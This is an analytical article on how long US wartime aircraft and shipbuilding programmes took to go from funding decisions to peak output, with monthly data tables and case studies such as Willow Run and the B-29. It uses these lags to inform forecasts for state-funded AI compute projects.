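# From funding decision to peak output: how long wartime production took, and what that implies for state-funded AI compute

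## What counts as the lag between funding and peak output?

The lag between funding and peak output is the time from a government's decision to pay for a class of weapons to the month when factories deliver them at the highest rate. In the industrial wars of the twentieth century, this usually took years. A government that funded bombers in a crisis got almost no extra bombers for some time, because officials had to write contracts, firms had to put up buildings, find machine tools and train workers, and new production lines started slowly.

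Much of the best evidence comes from the United States between 1939 and 1945, where a small weapons industry grew very fast and the armed services counted finished weapons every month. Bokel and Clark's *Acquisition in World War II* puts American aircraft output in the war years at more than 231,000, from an industry that had previously received only limited orders.

The lag also matters for forecasts of national AI projects, in which a state buys or builds computing capacity with public money. A forecaster who assumes six months between the vote and working machines will predict a very different outcome from one who assumes four years, even if they agree on the budget. Such a project needs compute, meaning the capacity of AI chips that are installed, powered and working. Chips in a warehouse do not count, just as a bomber without engines did not count as a delivery. Wartime arms programmes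 offer dated cases of governments spending a great deal of money in a hurry, but we need to define what their lags measure before we can ask whether they carry over to data centres.

### One order, from request to payment

Consider a bomber that the US Army wanted in the summer of 1940. The War Department put it into a budget request, and the president sent the request to Congress. If Congress agreed, it passed an appropriation, a law that lets a government agency commit a stated sum of money. An appropriation buys nothing by itself. It gives officials permission to sign contracts, and the permission runs out: an agency must commit the money by the end of the fiscal year or return it to the Treasury, according to Briganti, Brunet and Sellemi (2026), in *Why Does GDP Move Before Government Spending?*

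The government commits money when it obligates it, usually by signing a contract. In peacetime this step was slow, because firms bid against one another for a lump-sum contract and the army had to specify every nut and bolt beforehand. Congress dismantled this routine in stages (dates from Bokel and Clark). The Educational Orders Act of June 1938 let the government place orders without competitive bids, so that large firms could learn to make complicated weapons. From March 1940 the government could accept the three lowest bids on a contract instead of one. The Speed-Up Act of June 1940 dropped bidding for certain items and let the government pay up to 30 percent of a contract's final cost early, so that the contractor could buy land and equipment and build. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the War Powers Act and an executive order did away with advertising, bids and bonds.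 Only contracts that set the contractor's profit as a percentage of cost remained illegal. The government could therefore turn a 1942 appropriation into contracts faster than a 1939 one, so some of the difference between early and late lags comes from changes in the law rather than in factories.

Production comes next. For a bomber, it starts with tooling, castings, forgings and engines, long before the aircraft leaves the plant. When the aircraft is complete, an inspector formally accepts it for the army. Most wartime output figures count these acceptances, so a bomber still waiting for its propellers on the last day of March was counted in April at the earliest.

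The outlay, or payment, often falls at delivery, but a contractor who drew the 30 percent advance in 1940 received a good part of the money before the army received any aircraft. Outlays are therefore a poor stand-in for output, and so are contract dates alone, since a contract can run for years. In American data from after 2000, Briganti and colleagues find that defence procurement contracts, weighted by value, last 4.2 years on average from award to full delivery, with a median of 5.4 years. The first items may arrive much earlier.

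### How far recorded spending trails authorization

Economists face a similar timing problem when they estimate how much a dollar of government spending adds to GDP. They need to know when the spending happens, but the US national accounts record it late for anything that takes long to build. While a contractor works on an aircraft, the accountants enter the unfinished machine as part of the contractor's inventories. On delivery, they reduce inventories and raise government investment by the same amount. GDP does not change at delivery because it already includes the work. Data on government purchases alone therefore show the spending only after much of the work is over.

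Briganti and colleagues, in their paper of April 2026, construct an earlier measure, which they call spending authorizations. They begin with defence budget authority, the legal power to commit money, for which there is one total per fiscal year. To find out in which part of the year officials used that power, they turn to the value of the contracts that the Department of Defense awarded in each quarter. Write C for a quarter's contracts, C̄ for the average of C over the fiscal year, and B for the year's budget authority. Their figure for the quarter is then

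A = C + (B − C̄).

The formula adds the same constant to each quarter's contracts so that the four quarters average B, which leaves the changes from quarter to quarter as they were. If contracts ran at annual rates of $40, $60, $100 and $120 billion, they averaged $80 billion. With budget authority of $200 billion, the formula adds $120 billion to each quarter, giving authorizations of $160, $180, $220 and $240 billion.

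This measure leads recorded government spending by three to four quarters. From 1947 to 2019, changes in contracts correlate most closely with changes in recorded defence procurement about three quarters later, and changes in annual budget authority match changes in recorded defence spending a year later. Briganti and colleagues also estimate how much of a year's recorded spending reflects that year's budget authority and how much reflects the previous year's. With the two weights forced to sum to one, the previous year's weight is 0.745. It is 0.663 if the data start in 1956, after the Korean War, whose enormous swing in spending dominates the longer series. The quarterly data from 1956 on are less clear, because authorizations help to predict recorded spending but recorded spending also helps to predict authorizations, which they attribute mainly to noise in quarterly figures.

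Three to four quarters is the average lag between two series of dollar amounts over seventy years. It covers everything the Pentagon pays for, including soldiers' wages, which involve no factory, so it doesn't measure how long a weapons programme takes. The lag can be longer for large equipment. In the build-up after 2001, contracts peaked in fiscal year 2008 and recorded procurement peaked roughly two years later.

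A constant delay is also a poor guide to when purchases will peak. Suppose Congress raises authorizations in each of ten successive quarters, and purchases follow each rise exactly three quarters later. Purchases then peak in the thirteenth quarter, three years after the first vote, even though the delay is always nine months. If Congress keeps raising authorizations for longer, the peak comes later.

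The estimate also does not cover the Second World War, because the quarterly series starts in 1947. Briganti and colleagues had no direct contract records for the years before 1951, so they inferred those contracts from working hours in aircraft factories and from recorded procurement.

### Lags to a share of the peak

For factories, a better definition starts from monthly acceptances. Let q(t) be the number of items a programme delivers in month t, and let Q be its highest monthly number. The lag to a share p of the peak is the number of months from the funding date to the first month in which q(t) is at least p × Q. The lags to 10%, 50%, 90% and 100% of the peak give a usable description of a programme, and the last of these is the lag to peak. The ramp is the period in which output climbs from its starting rate to Q.

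The lag to 10% of peak output shows roughly when a programme moved beyond trial quantities. The lag to 50% is the most useful single measure for comparison, because output is usually rising steeply at that point and a small error in the figures shifts the date by only a month or so. The lag to 90% is included because chance can determine which month is the peak. An extra week of good weather, or the arrival of a part missing from forty otherwise finished aircraft, can make March the record month even though output levelled off in the autumn.

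Leaving out the starting rate can make a programme look faster than it was. If a plant already made 60 aircraft a month when Congress voted the money, and later peaked at 500, it had passed 10% of its peak before the programme began, so its lag to 10% is zero. Monthly production is also a flow, whereas an air force fights with a stock, meaning all the aircraft produced so far and still in use. Churchill (1948) gives figures for the stock in *The Gathering Storm*, the first volume of his war memoirs: five fighter squadrons with the new Hurricanes in September 1938, twenty-six squadrons of modern fighters in July 1939, and about forty-seven in July 1940.

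The stock of equipment lags behind the rate of production. If output climbs in a straight line from nothing to 500 items a month over 40 months, the factories have made 10,000 items when they reach the peak, as many as they would have made in 20 months at full rate. Compute also accumulates, since chips keep working for years after delivery. A project may therefore have enough machines before or after deliveries peak, depending on how many it needs. In *Geoeconomic Stress and European Defence Readiness*, Kancs (2026) distinguishes stocks from production for present-day armies, since a country with full depots and slow factories can look strong in the opening phase of a war and run short later.

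### Which date to count from

Each of these lags needs a starting point, and there are several candidates in the American case because money for rearmament came in waves. The US Army Chief of Staff's *Biennial Reports* divide the period at May 1940, when German armies broke through in Western Europe. Before then, the War Department's funding requests were cut despite growing public interest in defence. In the next phase, roughly the fiscal year from July 1940 to June 1941, Congress readily appropriated billions. The army's regular budget for that year, the U.S. Congress's *Military Appropriation Act, 1941* (1940), became law on 13 June 1940, and larger supplements followed within months.

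| Date | Decision | Stage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 1939 | Roosevelt's message to Congress on defence | Request | About $525 million, including $300 million for army aircraft |
| 16 May 1940 | Roosevelt's message that set a goal of 50,000 aircraft a year | Request | About $1.2 billion |
| 13 June 1940 | Military Appropriation Act, 1941 | Appropriation | About $1.5 billion |
| 9 September 1940 | Second supplemental defence appropriation for fiscal 1941 | Appropriation | About $5 billion |
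| 27 March 1941 | First Lend-Lease appropriation, for arms to allies, under the act of 11 March | Appropriation | $7 billion |
| 17 December 1941 | First large defence appropriation after Pearl Harbor | Appropriation | About $10 billion |
| 30 January 1942 | Supplemental appropriation, chiefly for army aircraft | Appropriation | About $12.5 billion |

The dates in this table are more reliable than the sums, which are round figures of the kind found in general accounts and have not been checked against the statutes. Some sums combine cash with authority to sign contracts before the cash was provided. Adding them up can also count the same money twice, because a request and the law that granted it can appear on separate lines.

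For the same month of peak output, the choice of starting date can change the lag by almost three years. The request of January 1939 came 17 months before the act of June 1940, which came 18 months before the first appropriation after Pearl Harbor, in December 1941. This choice strongly affects the aircraft lags.

The middle of 1940 is the starting point closest to the situation a forecaster usually has in mind, in which a government decides within a few weeks to spend on an entirely different scale. The sum of January 1939 was too small to produce a factory on the scale of 1943. Measuring from December 1941 leaves out the slowest part of the work, because Army deliveries had by then been rising rapidly for a year and a half, and much of the money appropriated after Pearl Harbor went to plants that earlier money had built.

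Some preparation had begun even before June 1940. *Industrial Mobilization*, a history of the American war economy, notes that Britain and France had placed war orders with American industry in 1939 and 1940. Some firms had therefore begun to expand on foreign money before Congress voted the large sums. The educational orders had also given a few companies practice in making weapons, although Congress eventually put only about $50 million into them. Both kinds of order made the lag from June 1940 somewhat shorter than it would have been for an unprepared industry, so a state that starts from nothing should expect a longer lag.

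### When the peak is not a limit

Peak output doesn't always mark the point at which factories could do no more, because output also stops rising when the customer stops ordering. According to the *Statistical Review* of the Army Service Forces, the command that supplied the American army, production held up after the German surrender until Japan's sudden capitulation brought immediate cutbacks and cancellations. Earlier cutbacks, made while the fighting continued, ended some production ramps before the plants had reached their limit.

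Such a cut moves the peak and also lowers Q, which all four lags depend on. Suppose a hypothetical programme reaches 50 aircraft a month after 12 months, 250 after 24, 450 after 33 and its peak of 500 after 42. In a second version of the programme, the air force reduces its orders in month 30, when output is 400, and the factories are otherwise unchanged.

| Lag, in months from the funding date | Orders continue, peak of 500 a month | Orders cut in month 30, peak of 400 a month |
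|---|---|---|
| To 10% of peak | 12 | 11 |
| To 50% of peak | 24 | 22 |
| To 90% of peak | 33 | 28 |
| To peak | 42 | 30 |

The lag to peak shrinks by a year, though nobody built anything faster, while the lags to 10% and 50% barely move. This is a further reason to prefer the lag to 50% when comparing programmes that ended in different ways. It is also a reason to treat the lag to a peak that coincides with a cancellation as a lower bound on the time the factories would have needed to reach their limit.

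It is hard to establish afterwards how far below the limit a programme stopped, even if we know how much floor space and how many machines were unused. Kancs points out that spare capacity on paper may not be usable at once, because extra production can require specialised workers, explosives, tooling or test facilities that are not available. A factory with a third of its floor empty might have needed a month or a year to raise its output.

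### Churchill's rule

The best-known estimate of the whole lag is Churchill's rule of thumb in *The Gathering Storm* (Boston: Houghton Mifflin, 1948), Book One, chapter 18, "Munich Winter". He describes munitions production on a nationwide plan as a four-year task that yields nothing in the first year, very little in the second, a lot in the third and "a flood" in the fourth. On this pattern, monthly output would reach 10% of its peak in the second year or early in the third, and would peak no sooner than the fourth, more than 36 months after the start.

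Churchill had been minister of munitions in 1917 and 1918, so the rule draws on experience, but he stated it as part of an argument. He wanted to show that the year after the Munich agreement of September 1938, in which Britain and France gave way to Hitler over Czechoslovakia, had helped Germany more than the Allies. Germany, he wrote, was already in the third or fourth year of intense preparation, while Britain spent about a fifth as much and moved without the urgency of an emergency. He does not say which decision marks the start of the first year. He also gives no monthly production figures to support the rule, and a country with working arms factories produces something in its first year. These objections do not rule out the broader claim that most of the output arrives late.

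Churchill's rule is consistent with the three to four quarters that Briganti and colleagues found, because the two describe different situations. Churchill describes a country that has to build its arms industry before it can use it. In the American data after 1947, the average dollar went to an industry that already had plants, suppliers and trained workers. These are also in place by the third year of a mobilisation, so a dollar voted then becomes a weapon much sooner than a dollar voted in the first year.

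Churchill returned to the subject as prime minister during the Korean War, in a speech that Briganti and colleagues quote at the start of their paper. On 6 December 1951 he told the House of Commons that Britain would not manage to spend the £1,250 million planned for that year and that part of the programme would have to roll forward. He said he had seen several munitions programmes and never one that "did not lag behind the plans".

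## How long did American aircraft take to reach peak output?

Monthly deliveries of American military aircraft peaked in March 1944, 46 months after President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft in May 1940. Output had passed half of its peak after 30 months. These lags come from monthly acceptances in *Aircraft and Equipment*, part of the wartime statistical digest of the Army Air Forces. The count includes navy aircraft, experimental aircraft and Canadian production that the United States paid for.

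| Month | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 255 | 1,013 | 2,971 | 5,013 | 8,766 | 6,420 |
| February | 258 | 982 | 3,078 | 5,452 | 8,735 | 6,216 |
| March | 296 | 1,133 | 3,468 | 6,203 | 9,086 | 6,968 |
| April | 402 | 1,386 | 3,497 | 6,404 | 8,286 | 6,332 |
| May | 450 | 1,341 | 3,913 | 7,015 | 8,851 | 6,274 |
| June | 553 | 1,480 | 3,703 | 7,061 | 7,912 | 5,713 |
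| July | 576 | 1,459 | 4,097 | 7,329 | 7,859 | 4,635 |
| August | 543 | 1,851 | 4,276 | 7,571 | 7,791 | 2,819 |
| September | 548 | 1,926 | 4,303 | 7,575 | 7,465 | |
| October | 626 | 2,282 | 4,065 | 8,271 | 7,322 | |
| November | 683 | 2,128 | 4,815 | 8,758 | 6,632 | |
| December | 838 | 2,464 | 5,489 | 8,781 | 6,585 | |

The figure for March 1944 is probably a misprint with two digits swapped. Acceptances of the separate types add up to 9,068 that month, which also fits the total for the year. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, gives 9,113, apparently using a slightly wider count. All three figures give the same lags.

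### Forecasts and results

Factory acceptances were 450 aircraft in May 1940, about 5 percent of the later monthly peak. They passed 10 percent of the peak in January 1941, 8 months after Roosevelt's call, and 90 percent in October 1943, 41 months after it.

Officials used Roosevelt's figure of 50,000 aircraft both as a yearly rate and as a total. The factories reached both in August 1942, 27 months after his speech. Monthly output exceeded 4,167, a rate of 50,000 a year, for the first time, and the total built since the end of May 1940 reached 50,000. According to *Production Planning and Organization*, another chapter of the official history, William Knudsen, the car executive who took charge of production on Roosevelt's defence commission, had warned that 50,000 aircraft would take two and a half years. The factories took about three months less than that.

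The planners of 1940 predicted aircraft deliveries over 21 months fairly well but expected far too many in the first nine. In July 1940 the American services and the British agreed on deliveries of 12,899 aircraft by the end of March 1941. The factories delivered 6,933, just over half. The same schedule called for 33,467 by the end of March 1942, and monthly acceptances up to that date add up to 32,776, or 98 percent, though some of that recovery reflects larger orders placed in the meantime, and 46 percent of the aircraft were trainers.

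Roosevelt raised the goals again in January 1942, to 60,000 aircraft that year and 125,000 in 1943. Factories delivered 47,675 in 1942 and 85,433 in 1943. By August 1942, with eight months of rising output to judge from, Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, which directed the war economy, was telling him to expect no more than about 48,000 in 1942 and 92,000 in 1943.

### Why output stopped rising

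Output hardly changed between November 1943 and March 1944, and then it fell. Demand was part of the reason. In April 1943 General Henry Arnold, the commander of the Army Air Forces, already expected to have more bombers and fighters by midsummer than his combat units and schools could use. Combat losses had also been lower than his staff assumed. According to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the official history, the country had the facilities to make more munitions in 1944, but the services did not need them. The services cut aircraft programmes during the year, and employment in the plants under army supervision fell by more than 20 percent.

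By then the services also wanted heavier aircraft, and a four-engine bomber takes far more floor space and labour to build than a fighter. Counting each as one aircraft makes the levelling-off look sharper than it was.

The factories would therefore have needed at least 46 months to reach their limit. Monthly output also levelled off for five months before it declined, which suggests that the rise had already slowed for other reasons.

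### The effect of the starting date

| Starting date | To 10% of peak | To 50% | To 90% | To peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1939, Roosevelt's request for $300 million for army aircraft | 24 | 46 | 57 | 62 |
| May 1940, Roosevelt's call for 50,000 aircraft | 8 | 30 | 41 | 46 |
| October 1940, army contracts signed for 18,641 aircraft | 3 | 25 | 36 | 41 |
| December 1941, Pearl Harbor | 0 | 11 | 22 | 27 |

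All lags in the table are in months. The first row starts from a much smaller programme. According to an earlier part of the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the appropriations that followed the request covered 3,251 aircraft, about twice as many as the Air Corps had at the time. The factories would have built that many in eleven days at the March 1944 rate.

October 1940 appears in the table because that summer's appropriations took several months to turn into contracts. On 28 June Congress lowered the permitted profit on aircraft contracts from 12 to 8 percent of cost, and the manufacturers refused to sign. They also wanted to write off new factories against tax over five years instead of the existing sixteen to twenty, since the emergency might end long before that. In August, seven weeks after Congress had appropriated $400 million for 4,000 aircraft, the War Department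 had signed contracts for 33 of them. Congress met the manufacturers' main demands in early October, and by the end of that month the Air Corps had contracted for all the aircraft in the summer's appropriations.

From 15 August, while the dispute continued, the War Department let manufacturers buy tools, materials and equipment before they had contracts. These purchases cost more than the factory buildings. Manufacturers therefore made some use of the five months between the speech and the contracts, and the true starting point lies somewhere between the second and third rows.

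By the month of Pearl Harbor, output was already 27 percent of its later peak, and the government had committed more than a billion dollars to aircraft plants.

### What French and British orders paid for

American firms had a head start in 1940 because Britain and France had been buying aircraft from them for two years. In 1938 Britain ordered up to 250 Lockheed bombers for about $25 million, several times the company's annual revenue. Between the spring of 1938 and the outbreak of war in September 1939, the two countries ordered more than 1,500 aircraft, most of them trainers or older models. An arms embargo then stopped deliveries until Congress lifted it on 4 November 1939, on condition that the buyers paid cash and used their own ships.

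The large orders came in the spring of 1940. On 25 March Roosevelt allowed the Allies to buy the latest American models, and in April and May they ordered about 6,000 combat aircraft. After the fall of France, Britain took over the French contracts. By the autumn Britain planned to buy more than 14,000 aircraft and 25,000 engines, worth about $1.5 billion.

The buyers also paid for factories. According to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, by the end of June 1940 they had committed $72 million to plant extensions and to charges for faster production, and Britain added $51 million by February 1941. The money provided 6.3 million square feet of new floor space at seven airframe and three engine manufacturers, compared with the 9.5 million square feet the whole industry had occupied in January 1939. Lockheed more than doubled its floor space, and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney quadrupled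 its capacity between May 1938 and May 1940. Engine production benefited most, as foreign orders raised American engine capacity to about four times its earlier level, mostly before the American programme of June 1940 began.

The official history judges, without showing a calculation, that this expansion brought the American peak forward by as much as a year. If so, an industry without foreign customers would have taken up to 58 months from May 1940 to reach its peak. Secretary of War Henry Stimson made a stronger claim in February 1941, writing that without the British and French orders the country would have had only a small fraction of its existing aircraft plants. But he was writing to a leading senator three weeks before the Lend-Lease Act became law, and had strong reason to stress what Britain had done for American industry.

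The foreign contribution was small relative to the whole wartime expansion. Aircraft factories covered 175 million square feet by December 1943, and the foreign buyers' 6.3 million was less than 4 percent of that. Their $123 million was about 3 percent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945. The money was valuable because it came early, giving the established firms more room, workers and practice with large orders while the new government factories were still only plans.

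When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, none of the new combat-aircraft plants authorized since the programme of June 1940, eighteen months earlier, had delivered an aircraft. The rise from 450 aircraft a month to 2,464 came almost entirely from older plants, their extensions and a few new trainer factories. Twelve large pre-war plants, much enlarged, produced more than half of all airframe weight between 1940 and 1944.

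### Willow Run

The best-known of the new plants was Ford's bomber factory at Willow Run, near Ypsilanti, Michigan. Most car makers showed little interest in aircraft work in 1940, although Henry Ford had announced that he could build 1,000 aircraft of a standard design a day. The factory's record lets us follow one plant from decision to peak output.

On 16 November 1940 Roosevelt approved a programme to build 3,600 bombers a year, 1,200 of them with four engines. By the end of the year the Air Corps had brought in Ford to make 100 sets of parts a month for the B-24, a heavy bomber designed by Consolidated. Other firms would assemble the parts in Texas and Oklahoma. In the spring of 1941 the government enlarged the plan to 150 sets of parts and 200 complete bombers a month, which roughly tripled the planned factory.

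Ford broke ground at Willow Run on 18 April 1941, according to a chronology by Sherman. Workers poured the concrete floor on 25 June, and production started in November. This must have been production of parts, because *Inside the Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, dates the first bomber's flight from the airfield to September 1942. By then the Detroit press was attacking Ford for the delay, and critics called the plant "Willit Run?" Nearly 1,000 people had worked around the clock to design the tooling, and Ford had divided the aircraft into 69 major subassemblies.

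The first bomber came 17 months after the ground-breaking and 22 months after Roosevelt approved the bomber programme. Ford delivered 24 bombers in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944. Monthly output peaked at 428 in August 1944, 40 months after the ground-breaking and 45 months after the approval.

| B-24s accepted, by plant | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated, San Diego (existing plant, enlarged) | 169 | 1,123 | 2,345 | 2,450 | 631 |
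| Ford, Willow Run (new) | 0 | 24 | 1,291 | 3,991 | 1,486 |
| Consolidated, Fort Worth (new) | 0 | 9 | 1,123 | 1,611 | 0 |
| Douglas, Tulsa (new) | 0 | 8 | 394 | 562 | 0 |
| North American, Dallas (enlarged for B-24s after Pearl Harbor) | 0 | 0 | 61 | 905 | 0 |

The designer's own plant in San Diego was at nearly its full rate in 1943, about a year ahead of Ford's Willow Run plant. In 1942, San Diego delivered almost 50 times as many B-24s as Willow Run. Ford still made more B-24s than San Diego over the war because it eventually ran at a much higher rate. In 1944, Willow Run produced more airframe weight than any other American plant.

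Ford's Willow Run plant seems to have reached its planned output about as fast as the average new aircraft plant. *The Production Record* calls Ford later than most other airframe makers in getting into production, and in September 1943 the army command in charge of procurement lost faith in the company's delivery schedule and proposed that the government take over the management. But many of the firms that got into production sooner were extending factories that already made aircraft, which took about 21 months. New assembly plants took 31 months on average from the start of construction to full operation, including 18 months to the first acceptable aircraft. Ford took 17 months to its first aircraft. Its output averaged 108 aircraft a month in 1943. If output rose steadily through that year, it reached the planned 200 a month around the end of the year, some 32 months after ground-breaking.

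Popular accounts of the plant often mention a bomber an hour, and the Henry Ford museum's page *Willow Run Bomber Plant* gives one every 63 minutes. The plant built 428 bombers in August 1944, or one every 104 minutes around the clock. The museum's figure is possible only if it counts working hours, which would imply about 450 of them that month. The plant did not sustain that rate, averaging 333 bombers a month in 1944. Mac's Motor City Garage credits the plant with nearly 9,000 bombers, but that total includes 1,893 sets of parts that other firms assembled.

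### Trainers, fighters and bombers

The lag differed widely between aircraft types, which the total doesn't show. Every lag in the next table starts in May 1940 to make the types comparable, although the government decided to mass-produce some of them later.

| Type | Accepted in May 1940 | Highest month | To 10% of peak | To 50% | To 90% | To peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 208 | 1,995 (December 1942) | 0 | 17 | 31 | 31 |
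| Medium bombers | 3 | 744 (June 1943) | 13 | 25 | 36 | 37 |
| Fighters | 106 | 3,534 (March 1944) | 15 | 37 | 45 | 46 |
| Heavy bombers | 0 | 1,509 (March 1944) | 22 | 38 | 46 | 46 |
| Very heavy bombers (B-29) | 0 | 375 (July 1945) | 44 | 55 | 60 | 62 |

Trainer output peaked 15 months before total aircraft output. The designs were ready, and two plants had delivered more than 1,100 of the standard models during 1940. Trainers were also cheap and simple. In 1942 an AT-6, the advanced trainer, cost about $26,000, while a B-24 bomber cost about $304,000. North American's Dallas plant, which had delivered nothing in 1940, delivered 711 AT-6s in 1941 and 3,697 in 1942. Willow Run had produced only 24 bombers by the end of 1942. A new factory could therefore reach high output quickly if it made something simple that the firm already knew how to build.

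But the simplicity of trainers explains less of their early peak than it appears to. Between May 1940 and December 1942 trainer output rose almost tenfold, while fighter output rose more than elevenfold, from 106 to 1,224 a month. Trainers started from a much higher level because the Air Corps gave them priority over combat aircraft, and they stopped growing sooner because the services needed fewer once the training programme had passed its height. By December 1944 trainer output had fallen to 292 a month. Boeing's Wichita plant made 2,643 primary trainers in 1943 and 708 in 1944, and switched to B-29s.

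The same thing happened to medium bombers. Martin's plant in Omaha built 1,215 B-26s in 1943 and 284 in 1944, and then only B-29s. Operating plants that switched to another type took 28 months on average to reach full production. For much of that time they were still winding down the old type, so they lost less output than a 28-month delay would imply.

Fighters are the clearest evidence that an existing design shortens the lag. Curtiss began designing the P-40 in 1937 and was already producing it when Roosevelt spoke. It delivered 778 in 1940, 2,246 in 1941 and a peak of 4,454 in 1942. Republic began designing the P-47 in July 1940. Factories delivered one in 1941, 532 in 1942, 4,428 in 1943 and 7,065 in 1944. The 37 months that fighters as a class took to reach half their peak reflect both the early rise of older models and the later, much larger rise of newer ones.

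*The Production Record* gives dates for the start of design and for the 500th acceptance, by which point a type was in quantity production.

| Aircraft | Design begun | 500th accepted | Months from May 1940 to the 500th |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-40 fighter | March 1937 | November 1940 | 6 |
| B-17 heavy bomber | August 1934 | April 1942 | 23 |
| P-51 fighter | May 1940 | May 1942 | 24 |
| B-24 heavy bomber | September 1938 | June 1942 | 25 |
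| P-47 fighter | July 1940 | December 1942 | 31 |
| B-29 very heavy bomber | June 1940 | July 1944 | 50 |

Starting a design early did not guarantee fast production. Boeing began the B-17 in 1934, but until June 1940 the Air Corps never ordered more than 25 in a single production contract, so the company had a finished design but no large production line. North American began the P-51 in the month of Roosevelt's speech, yet delivered its 500th almost as early as Boeing delivered its 500th B-17. A single-engine fighter was easier to put into production than a four-engine bomber. Among the new designs of 1940, the two fighters took 24 and 31 months to reach 500 deliveries, and the B-29 took 50.

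The lag for heavy bombers looks long partly because production started from nothing. Factories delivered none between April and June 1940, and 61 in the whole year. The decision to mass-produce them also came later than the speech. Counted from Roosevelt's approval of the bomber programme in November 1940, production reached 10 percent of its peak in 16 months, half in 32 and the peak in 40. On 4 May 1941 Roosevelt asked for 500 heavy bombers a month. Factories delivered 10 that June and first passed 500 a month in March 1943, 22 months after the request.

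Money voted after Pearl Harbor went almost entirely to aircraft designed before it. According to *AAF Aircraft of World War II*, another chapter of the official history, every type that the Army Air Forces fought with was in production or under development before December 1941. Weapons rarely took less than three years to go from conception to combat, and often took five or more. The lags in this section therefore leave out most of the development time for the older types but include nearly all of it for the B-29.

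### The B-29

The B-29 was the largest bomber that American factories built in quantity during the war, and its production took the longest to ramp up. Boeing began designing it in June 1940 and agreed around May 1941 to build a plant for it in Wichita, more than a year before the prototype flew in September 1942. After Pearl Harbor the government added an assembly plant for Bell in Marietta, Georgia. Boeing's plant in Renton, Washington, and Martin's in Omaha also built B-29s.

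Building factories before the B-29 had flown saved time and let Wichita deliver the first production model in July 1943, ten months after the prototype's first flight. It also meant that the Army Air Forces accepted aircraft that still had many faults, and *The Production Record* describes the B-29 as having its service testing in combat. Modification centres, where workers altered aircraft after acceptance, used much of their capacity on the B-29. One in Birmingham, Alabama, employed between 8,000 and 9,000 people and devoted most of its work to it. For the B-29 in particular, acceptance came before a crew could fly the aircraft into combat.

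| B-29s accepted, by plant | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 (to August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, Wichita | 87 | 722 | 786 |
| Boeing, Renton | 0 | 139 | 859 |
| Bell, Marietta | 4 | 201 | 447 |
| Martin, Omaha | 1 | 99 | 415 |

Wichita built almost all of the programme's aircraft in 1943 and most of them in 1944. The other three plants started production a year or more later, and together they delivered more than twice as many aircraft as Wichita in 1945. With Wichita alone, the programme would have peaked at a much lower rate. The time the whole programme took to reach its peak therefore depended on when the last large plant got into production.

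Monthly B-29 output reached 10 percent of its peak in January 1944, 43 months after the start of design, and half in December 1944, after 54 months. It was 350 in May 1945, 370 in June and 375 in July, by which time output of all aircraft had fallen to about half its peak. The small gains in June and July suggest that B-29 output was close to its ceiling, but Japan surrendered in August, before this could be confirmed, so the 61 months from the start of design to peak are a lower bound.

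## How long did merchant ships and warships take?

Monthly deliveries of Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ship of the war, peaked in May 1943, 28 months after President Roosevelt announced the programme. The Navy ordered its first large wartime aircraft carriers six months before that announcement and commissioned the most carriers of this kind in 1944, about four years after the order. Aircraft took 46 months, which falls between these two cases.

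### Merchant ships before 1941

The Maritime Commission, a federal agency, ran the merchant programme under the Merchant Marine Act of 1936. In 1937 the country had 10 shipyards with 46 slipways (the sloping berths where workers assemble hulls) that could take ocean-going ships 400 feet long. Naval work occupied half of them, according to the U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress for the Period Ended June 30, 1942* (1943). The Commission planned to build 50 ships a year for ten years, and doubled that schedule in 1939 as war approached.

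The U.S. Maritime Commission signed its first contract in October 1937, for a large passenger liner, the *America*, and the yard delivered it 33 months later, in July 1940, according to the commission's *Report to Congress for the Period Ended October 25, 1941* (1941). Annual deliveries come from the commission's *Report to Congress for the Period Ended June 30, 1945* (1946).

| Year | Liberty ships | Other vessels | Total | Million deadweight tons |
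|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 0 | 28 | 28 | 0.3 |
| 1940 | 0 | 54 | 54 | 0.6 |
| 1941 | 2 | 101 | 103 | 1.2 |
| 1942 | 542 | 218 | 760 | 8.1 |
| 1943 | 1,232 | 717 | 1,949 | 19.3 |
| 1944 | 727 | 1,059 | 1,786 | 16.3 |
| 1945, to June | 84 | 613 | 697 | 7.0 |

Deadweight tonnage is the weight a ship can carry. The "other vessels" range from fast tankers to tugs and barges.

The 1937 programme had produced 82 ships by the end of 1940. The Commission credited it with sparing the country the long delays of the First World War, but the Commission was judging its own work. Most of the extra ships built in 1942 came from yards that did not exist in 1940.

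### The first Liberty ship

The emergency programme began in the autumn of 1940, when a British mission arrived to order 60 simple cargo ships, according to *Workhorse of the Fleet*, Bourneuf's (1990) history of the Liberty ships. The mission found too few free slipways, so it arranged for new yards in Maine and California.

Admiral Emory Land, the Commission's chairman, did not want to copy the British ship for the American fleet. In November 1940 he told the White House that the country should start no new shipyards beyond the plants for the British order. He wrote that going further would bring "waste, extravagance, inefficiency" and disappointment over quick deliveries. He estimated that builders of the simple ship, with an old-fashioned piston steam engine, could deliver the first in 11 months and then 100 a year from 27 slipways. Builders of the Commission's own faster cargo ships would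 need 15 months for the first and could then deliver 50 a year from 25 slipways.

Roosevelt overruled him. On 28 December 1940 he authorized facilities for 200 simple ships and provided $36 million in contract authority from his emergency fund. He announced the programme on 3 January 1941. The Commission could therefore start on the yards before Congress appropriated $313.5 million for the ships on 6 February.

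A new yard in Baltimore laid the first keel on 30 April 1941, four months after Roosevelt's authorization, and delivered the ship, the *Patrick Henry*, 244 days later, at the end of December. The first ship therefore took 12 months from authorization, roughly a third of it to get the yard ready and two thirds to build the ship. Land's estimate of 11 months was nearly right, but he greatly underestimated the later rate. He forecast fewer than four Liberty ships per slipway in 1943, and the yards delivered about eight.

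### Building yards and building ships

The Commission assigned the first 200 ships to seven new yards and began laying keels before the yards were complete. Four yards began ships between 30 April and 24 May 1941. By October the Commission had 131 new slipways finished or under construction, and by the summer of 1942 it had provided for 243.

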